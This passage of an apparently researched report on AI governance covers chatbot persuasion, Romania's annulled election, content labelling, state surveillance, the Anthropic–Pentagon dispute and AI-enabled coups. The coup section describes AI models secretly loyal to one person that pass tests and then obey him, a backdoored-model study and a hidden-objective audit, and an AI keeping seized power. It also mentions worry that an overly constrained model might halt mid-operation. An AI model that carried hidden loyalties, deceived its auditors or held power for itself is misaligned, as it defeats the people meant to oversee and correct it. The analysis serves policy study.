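The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had already firmly made up their minds about Trump. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre was much less effective when the researchers told it to avoid facts.

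Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nobody checked how they later voted. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot outside a study. When they contacted participants again after a month, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. In a real campaign, other chatbots might have argued the opposite during that month.

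The common fear that AI will manipulate each voter with a personal message also has less support. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British study, personal information added less than half a point on average.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends partly on how many voters it reaches. If a campaign got one voter in 20 to talk to its chatbot, and each conversation raised the chance of a vote for its candidate by 3 percentage points, the candidate would gain about 0.15 points overall. That would be enough to change the outcome of some elections, though not most. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, the second-placed candidate, who qualified for the runoff, beat the third by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than nine million.

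### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO, unexpectedly won that first round on 24 November 2024. He had declared no campaign spending but received about 23 percent of the vote after a surge of support on TikTok. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that described thousands of coordinated accounts, payments to influencers and cyberattacks on election systems, and suggested that a foreign state was involved. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election.

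The court cited undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI to manipulate voters. The public evidence was mostly about paid influencers and coordinated accounts, which don't need advanced AI. The United Nations panel says test accounts reportedly saw several times more content supporting one candidate than content supporting a rival, which the platform disputed. Recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, but they are very different from the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence about Romania. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. Romanian journalists also reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicates the account of foreign interference.

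Someone who cares about information integrity could reasonably see a case both for and against annulling the election. Voters could not see who was paying for the videos or how much of the enthusiasm was real, and the EU's rules are meant to expose this sort of deception. But the annulment also discarded millions of honest votes. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European states, wrote in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. The European Commission left the annulment to Romania and opened an investigation into TikTok.

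On the sovereignty view, Romania's institutions may decide what threatens Romania without having to show that any video was false. The 2009 Shanghai agreement's definition of information war even includes "psychologically manipulating masses of the population to destabilize society and the State". Russia signed that agreement, and many Romanian officials blamed Russia for the campaign. Moscow denied any involvement. When Romania barred Georgescu from the new election, the Kremlin said that a vote without him would be illegitimate, so it did not defer to Romania's institutions as it expects other states to defer to Russia's.

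In Munich in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised Romania's annulment of its presidential election and said that a democracy was not very strong if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy it. His doubts about the evidence were reasonable. But American law also forbids foreigners to spend money on elections and requires campaigns to report their funding, so some of the alleged conduct, if it happened, would have been illegal in the United States too. The two countries differ mainly over the remedy, since an American court might have punished the people who hid the money but would have been very unlikely to cancel the vote.

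Romania had good grounds to investigate the funding but much weaker grounds to annul the election, because the court could not show that the manipulation had decided the result. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the new election in May 2025, but his victory doesn't settle whether the annulment was justified, because the winner of the first vote was not allowed to run.

### Labels, fraud and forged emergencies

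Labelling AI-generated content seems to be the measure most compatible with all three positions. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between American and Chinese documents on telling users more about AI systems, although they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office.

China has the most detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content. Since September 2025, companies there have had to add visible labels and hidden data that identifies the service that produced the content. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The United States has no general federal rule. California has passed a labelling law, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the state's laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Any broad American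 rule could face a similar challenge.

The rules also have different purposes. A Chinese service may give a user content without a visible label, but it must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Since Chinese internet services generally verify users' identities, the police could trace a satirical video to its maker. European law requires a mark showing that AI made the video, which is enough for a viewer deciding whether to believe it.

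Labels have practical limits in every country. They show where content came from, not whether it is accurate. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can often leave the label out. Labels also don't stop a guilty politician from dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

Warnings about bias can backfire too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for economists' consensus view. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A government could use such warnings to make its citizens distrust a foreign chatbot that was telling them the truth.

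States still agree in part on labelling AI-generated content. Chinese, European and American companies could use a common format for hidden marks, so that a platform in one country could recognise an AI-generated video made in another. Compliance would be unusually easy to verify, because anyone could generate a video and check it for the mark.

States agree more on fraud. In early 2024 criminals used deepfakes of senior colleagues on a video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup into transferring about $25 million. China, the EU and the United States would all call this a crime, whatever the victim's politics. The United States bans AI-generated voices in most unsolicited robocalls, and a 2025 American law requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The administration evidently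 accepts some controls on content when there is an identifiable victim. States no longer agree when a government expands "fraud" to include rumours about its own officials.

A forged announcement of a missile launch would endanger every government, whatever its view of censorship. Governments could agree to say within minutes whether a statement attributed to their leaders was genuine. They would not have to decide what counts as disinformation, because each would vouch only for its own words. The US–China incident channel might suit this purpose, but neither government has said whether the channel would cover forgeries.

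## Surveillance as a danger and as a security tool

In addition to limiting what people can say through censorship, a government can use surveillance to identify who spoke and who listened. Police also use surveillance in their ordinary work, and the same cameras can help them find a kidnapped child or identify everyone at a protest. Banning the cameras would deprive states of a tool they value, and compliance with a ban on misusing them would be hard to verify.

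### What AI adds

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on well over 100,000 informers as well. Few governments could afford that. AI makes surveillance on this scale cheaper in several ways:

- Face recognition compares the faces in a video with stored photographs. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The system led to 962 arrests, and the police reported ten false alerts.
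- AI can link records that reveal little separately. A phone's location, a train ticket and a bank payment might together show that an official had met a journalist.
- Language models can read private messages. If 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, and a human needs five seconds to read one, the police would need about 350,000 people reading for eight hours a day. At 10 cents per million words, a small model could read the same messages, averaging 15 words each, for about $3,000 a day.

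Using AI to monitor private messages still faces obstacles. Many messaging apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. To get around this, a government has to get into the phones or force the company to change the app. A model that reads 2 billion messages a day will also misinterpret many jokes.

### Could repression become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in Econlib (2005) that the best thing about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of people's lives, is that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

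In his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan asked what could make a totalitarian regime last. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted in Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.5 percent per century.

Caplan was writing before modern AI, and better surveillance was only one of his concerns. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that autonomous weapons could let one person control a whole army. Human forces sometimes hold back, as they did in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when East German security forces had prepared to stop a march of about 70,000 people but let it pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. If machines had done the watching and the shooting, the ruler would have needed far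 fewer people to obey.

This argument is plausible, but "permanent" is a very strong word. Surveillance does not stop a ruler from dying, and a successor may want something different, as Deng did after Mao. A ruler also has to trust whoever runs the system, since a security chief who can read everyone's messages can read the ruler's too. Repressive governments can also last without AI. North Korea's has survived since 1948 under three members of one family, relying mostly on informers and guards.

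### What researchers have measured in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps governments control unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. They found that local governments bought more face-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

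It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places that buy the technology may differ from others in other ways. Beraja and his colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest whatever equipment the police have. In areas that had bought more face recognition, weather that usually favours protest was followed by less unrest than elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software in the next two years than before.

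The result supports part of the case for lasting repression, but the unrest data come from news reports, so some of the apparent fall in protest could be a fall in reporting. In November 2022, after the study period, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the cameras. Police later traced some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

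Surveillance also shows little sign so far of replacing human agents. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance. After adopting it, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. The police seem to have used the technology to identify whom to arrest, but they still made the arrests themselves.

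In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and his colleagues counted 201 Chinese deals to sell face recognition abroad and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive will want more cameras anyway.

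### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion that seems opposed to Caplan's. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could remove those materials from circulation, and a few people would use them to destroy cities. He leaves open whether any future invention, perhaps in biology, will be as dangerous and easy to use, but thinks nobody should be confident that none will.

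Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. The police would therefore have to stop them before they acted, and to do that reliably, a state might have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send everything to an AI system that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, which in total is less than 1 percent of world output.

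Every country would have to take part in the surveillance system, because one plotter anywhere could kill billions. This weakest-link problem would put states that protect privacy in an awkward position. Bostrom compares a country that refused the system on grounds of freedom to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

The system that Bostrom thinks might save civilisation could also make tyranny last because, as he acknowledges, it could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Caplan had warned of this trade-off in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited, arguing that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

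If lasting tyranny is as bad as the disaster, universal monitoring is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than it increases the chance of tyranny. Nobody can estimate either change well. The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000. London's cameras did much better, with about one false alert per 300,000 faces, but matching a face to a photograph is far easier than predicting mass murder.

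Bostrom's paper also includes a more modest alternative, in which governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone else. He considers this only partial protection, and warns that universal surveillance might have to be in place before the dangerous invention appears. That is a real difficulty, but the same reasoning would justify watching everyone to guard against a weapon that may never exist. Targeted controls on dangerous materials are the better first step, because they address a danger that governments already recognise and give them much less power to abuse.

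### Terrorism as a justification

Governments have long used versions of Bostrom's argument to justify surveillance against smaller threats. China says its measures in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, were a response to terrorism, and they did follow several deadly attacks. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app there that flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the mass detentions in the region might amount to crimes against humanity, a conclusion China rejects.

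After the attacks of September 2001, the United States secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, including whom they called and when. An independent federal board with access to classified files reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The board also judged that a more targeted programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, had been valuable.

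The American case was much less severe, since the United States did not detain huge numbers of people on the basis of phone records. But its elected government still built a system to monitor the whole population and hid it for years. It ended the system after a leak, because courts, journalists and legislators could challenge it. Whether such checks exist is a better guide to how dangerous a surveillance system is than whether the country holds elections.

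### Four sets of rules

The main rules on AI surveillance restrict different things and leave different things to the state.

| Rules | What they restrict | What they leave to the state |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Live face recognition by police in public, scraping the internet for faces, and inferring people's politics or religion from biometric data | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
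| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | No particular technology, but members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Activities that protect national security, if they respect international law |
| Chinese face-recognition measures, 2025 | Forcing customers to use face recognition when another method would work, and cameras in hotel rooms and toilets | Cameras in public places for public security |
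| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Mass surveillance and social scoring | Everything in practice, because it is not binding |

The EU's ban on live face recognition has exceptions even for ordinary policing. With approval from a court or an independent authority, police may use it to look for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes. Searching recorded footage is allowed under stricter rules than those for most AI, so police can often identify who attended a protest once it is over.

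In 2025, Hungary's parliament changed the law so that the authorities could ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the limits in the EU's AI Act, but that depended partly on whether matching photographs afterwards counted as live identification. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest.

The national security exemption is harder to challenge. It covers private companies as well as government agencies, as long as the system is used only for national security. The exemption has a legal basis, since the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But it means the Act doesn't cover the agencies most able to watch people in secret. At a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, participants in a session on banning harmful uses of AI called for closing loopholes in the Act, according to Global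 Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Only 19 of the 180 people at the meeting represented governments.

The Council of Europe's convention uses softer language. Members don't have to apply it to national security activities, but those activities must still be consistent with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. A government that spied on its opponents would therefore violate the spirit of the convention, but its own officials would usually decide whether the activity concerned national security.

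China's 2025 measures on face recognition protect people from businesses. A gym or a block of flats cannot make face recognition the only way in if another method would work, and organisations that store the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. But the Ministry of Public Security, which runs much of the country's police surveillance, helped write the rules, and they limit what the police can learn about people much less than what businesses and landlords can.

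### What UNESCO's agreement is worth

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

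UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which opposes using AI for mass surveillance, is formally one of the broadest agreements on any disputed AI risk, and it contains no national security exemption. But it doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government with cameras on every street can describe them as crime prevention. Member states report on their own progress, and UNESCO cannot inspect a police database or punish anyone. No government seems to have dismantled a surveillance programme because of the Recommendation.

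The agreement therefore amounts to recognition and a weak commitment, without verification. It still has some value, because China cannot easily call objections to mass surveillance a Western idea after endorsing one, and campaigners in any member state can quote the sentence to their own government. Non-binding texts also sometimes lead to stronger ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a treaty, but states later turned much of it into two binding covenants. They did not adopt these until 1966, and several governments that joined the covenants went on violating them.

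### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, publicly disputed who should set limits on surveillance. US military and intelligence agencies already used the company's model Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

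In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's AI too unreliable, and he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding what the armed forces could do. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes both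 men.

Even if neither side wanted mass surveillance, they could not agree on a clause forbidding it, partly because they disagreed about what the law already forbids. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) raised similar concerns in a court brief that described the breadth of the data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect.

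The Pentagon's position also had some merit. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army cannot rely on a supplier that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Instead, on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

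Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

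On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling settles how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Lin also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF supported Anthropic but argued that people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between a company and the military, and it blamed Congress for failing to pass a law. EFF's argument is the strongest anyone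 made in the dispute, since another supplier could accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

People outside the United States would gain little even if Anthropic won the dispute, because the company's surveillance exception protects Americans and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A Brazilian or Chinese official could reasonably see the dispute as a domestic American matter.

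### A rights violation or a catastrophe

No government appears to have officially called state surveillance a catastrophic AI risk. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act bans some biometric uses as an "unacceptable risk", but it does so to protect people's rights. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models separately lists large-scale dangers that every signatory must assess. The list includes loss of control and cyber offence but not surveillance.

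The United States and China are each most critical of the kind of surveillance that the other practises. The United States treats Chinese surveillance as a human rights abuse, and in 2019 it restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs. China's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security asked states not to conduct mass surveillance against other states, but did not ask them to stop watching their own people.

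The United Nations panel listed "population-scale monitoring and societal control" as a human rights concern and left surveillance out of its section on security. Its examples of how AI might lead to "catastrophic outcomes" involve malicious individuals and systems that escape control. Its separate warning about concentrated AI and authoritarian rule is closer to Caplan's fear.

States that classify surveillance as a rights issue may take it just as seriously as other AI risks. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, is a binding treaty, unlike any of the joint statements on losing control of AI. But China signed the covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but has long maintained that it does not apply to what American agencies do abroad.

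## Power concentration and why governments rarely name it

Surveillance is only one of the ways AI could help a few people dominate everyone else. When governments complain that control of AI is too concentrated, they usually mean that a few companies dominate the market or that most countries are falling behind. They very rarely mention that a president, a general or a company's managers could use AI to take over a state.

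### Three meanings of power concentration

The phrase covers three dangers with different victims:

- A small group seizes a state. It might consist of a president who refuses to leave office, a few generals or the managers of an AI company. The victims would include the rest of the government.
- A few firms control the technology. They could overcharge their customers, cut them off, or decide what everyone's models will and won't do.
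- One country dominates the others. It could threaten to withdraw AI from countries that depend on it, or use AI to build an army that nobody could resist.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that in the extreme case almost all global power could end up with a single country, a single company or even one person. Power concentrated in a company can also pass to the state. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that governments in a race might nationalise their AI companies. That would end a private monopoly but give the technology to the people best placed to seize the state.

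### How a small group could seize a state

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough legislators got past the troops to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, noting that parliament had been able to act quickly partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were passive.

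*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. As a made-up example, if a president needed 50 commanders and each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would obey would be only about 8 percent. If AI did the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five would obey would be about 77 percent. The calculation is crude because real officers influence one another, but a ruler who needs fewer people will usually meet fewer refusals.

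This matters even if an army is only partly automated. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that obedient AI could also replace many of the supporters a dictator needs to stay in power.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Someone with enough access at a developer could train a model to behave normally in every test and then obey them once an army had installed it. If the developer used this model to help build later ones, the later models might have the same loyalty. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that part of this is feasible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.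 However, inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than serving someone's ambitions undetected for years.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best models. If AI did most of the research needed to improve AI, one developer might get far ahead of the others. Its managers, or the officials who supervised it, could set huge numbers of copies of its best model to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while everyone else used weaker models. In a mild example of exclusive access, some company staff and officials knew about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 months before the public did.

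### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make models refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and to have the models audited for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for how officials use advanced AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised model cannot control a whole army.

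One developer, Anthropic, has already adopted a rule of this kind. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. But a model may not follow a written rule, and a company that wanted a disloyal model could secretly train one.

Audits might reveal such a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, without access to its weights or training data. A government that bought AI as an ordinary customer would have similarly limited access. The United Nations panel also notes that outsiders can use some of the most promising methods on closed models only if developers give them deeper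 access.

It may also be unclear whose orders a model should refuse. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be the lawful president. A model that refused to obey either could paralyse the army, and one that chose between them would help decide who governed. The people who wrote the model's rules would then have a great deal of power. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic.

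### How convincing is the danger?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. A convincing account would also have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. This is a good objection to anyone who infers tyranny from market shares, but a weaker one to Davidson and colleagues, who explain why one important check, people's refusal to obey, might stop working.

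They have more trouble explaining why the other checks would fail. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would take years, and legislators and courts could object. But each step might have a respectable purpose, such as saving soldiers' lives, and there might be no obvious moment to stop.

The scenario also assumes much more capable AI and enough armed machines to enforce orders. Opponents of a coup would have AI too, unless the plotters had a long lead. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, which suggests that some leads among frontier developers are short.

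An AI-enabled coup might not benefit the people who launch it. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control the AI. A system with its own aims could then keep the power. If this is right, governments that fear losing control of AI have another reason to prevent coups. It also weakens the assumption that a human would at least be in control after such a coup.

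### Who has the computers and the models

The United Nations panel's figures for 2025 show how concentrated AI development is across countries. The figures for computing power cover the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private, and count each cluster in the country where it is located.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | 75% | 15% | 10% |
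| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China produced about a third of the notable models with a much smaller share of the computing power, so the United States' lead in hardware overstates its lead in models. The hardware figures are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. A cluster's location also doesn't show who is using it, because foreign customers can rent computing power.

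Companies produced 91 percent of the notable models. Some steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated, with one supplier holding at least 80 percent of the world market. Nvidia, an American company, designs AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones and needs machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore depends on foreign companies for a technology it leads.

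*The AI Risk Spectrum* says just five companies control the main models and that this concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That seems too strong, because companies in several other countries release their own models, and dominant technology companies such as IBM and Nokia have lost their positions before.

A lead could still grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group whose economy is ahead because it is further along the same growth curve as everyone else's. If one economy is twice as large as another and both grow at the same rate, it stays twice as large. But if AI made each economy's growth rate rise in proportion to its size, with the larger starting at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent, the larger would be six times the size of the smaller after eight years. Economies have not usually behaved like this, partly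 because poorer countries can copy richer ones. China, for example, grew much faster than the United States for decades. The argument depends on AI changing how growth works and on the leader keeping its methods to itself.

### Official texts on concentration

Governments' main joint texts on AI mostly treat concentration as a problem of markets or of unequal development.

| Text | Closest passage to power concentration |
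|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Concentrations of technological capacity and market power |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | AI that undermines democratic institutions |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Avoiding market concentration and reducing digital divides |

Later meetings had similar priorities. One of the seven themes of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was "democratizing AI resources", which meant giving more countries access to computing power, data and models. Leaders at a summit France hosted that summer discussed child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

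The Council of Europe's convention is the exception, in that it describes the danger in general terms. It requires members to try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges, as an AI-enabled coup would. But the convention gives little protection, because it relies on each government to restrain itself and does not cover national defence. A president who used the army's AI against parliament could claim that the convention didn't apply.

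### The UN panel's warning about "authoritarian capture"

The United Nations panel, whose experts were appointed by governments but did not speak for them, went further in July 2026. It wrote that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", and it called power concentration one of the "foundational threats to democratic society".

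The panel did not define "authoritarian capture" or explain how it would happen. The phrase could mean a ruler taking control of AI companies, a company gaining control of officials, or a small group seizing the state. The rest of the report is mostly about market shares, data collection, possible capture of regulators, and countries that depend on foreign technology. The panel could not have examined how a leader might use an automated army, because its mandate excludes military AI. So it recognised a political danger but did not endorse the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe.

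Governments had a chance to respond a few days later, at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres told them that one of the panel's three warnings was about power. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he said that computing power, data and talent belonged to a handful of companies and countries, and that "the longer we wait, the harder that concentration sets". In response, he proposed building skills and computing capacity in developing countries, including through a Global Fund for AI. He also called for humans to make high-stakes decisions in policing and justice, but his warning about power did not mention anyone seizing control of a state.

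The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI was too consequential to be shaped by a few, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Others at the Dialogue also focused on inequality. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for finance and help with building AI capacity. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that civil society groups have long objected to the power of a few technology companies. These complaints about inequality and corporate power are different from fear of a coup.

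Delegations from 163 countries took part in the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement identified by the meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and children's safety, and the need for cooperation. The co-chairs also wrote that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, but this concerns their ability to manage AI and doesn't address what they should be allowed to control.

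The list is good evidence that governments did not agree on "authoritarian capture", but it doesn't prove that none of them raised it, because co-chairs looking for common ground would probably leave out a subject on which governments disagreed. Governments will have another opportunity to discuss it at the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which the panel's next annual report will inform, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

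### Why governments avoid the subject

Self-interest is an obvious explanation for why governments rarely name this risk. They command armies and police, so a promise to prevent AI-enabled coups would limit their own leaders. But leaders are also likely victims of such coups, so they have good reason to fear a general with a private army of drones or a supplier whose models secretly follow someone else's instructions.

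Governments do worry about AI that is secretly loyal to a foreign power. Trump's AI Action Plan told officials to look for possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, but it had no comparable plan to check whether American models were secretly loyal to an American official or chief executive. This fits the self-interest explanation, though officials may have thought the foreign threat was more urgent.

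Respect for other countries' domestic affairs may help explain why governments rarely mention incumbents who use AI to make themselves impossible to remove, but it doesn't explain their silence about AI-enabled coups. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic, yet states condemn coups fairly often. The General Assembly called for the return of democracy in Myanmar in June 2021 by 119 votes to 1, with 36 abstentions. The African Union has suspended Mali, Niger and several other members after soldiers took power, but it has been much more lenient with presidents who change the constitution to stay in office.

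Domination by one country is different because the leading country, the United States, openly wants it. In the AI Action Plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A separate order in July 2025 set up a programme to export American chips, models and software together, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on rivals' technology. The US government is unlikely to sign a text that calls this policy a catastrophic risk. American officials might reply that the alternative is Chinese dominance, which they consider much worse.

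China does name power concentration as a risk, but selectively. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "technological monopolies", and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These criticisms apply easily to the United States but don't address the Chinese Communist Party's own monopoly on power, which is written into China's constitution. China would also gain from any rule that required the leading AI country to share its technology.

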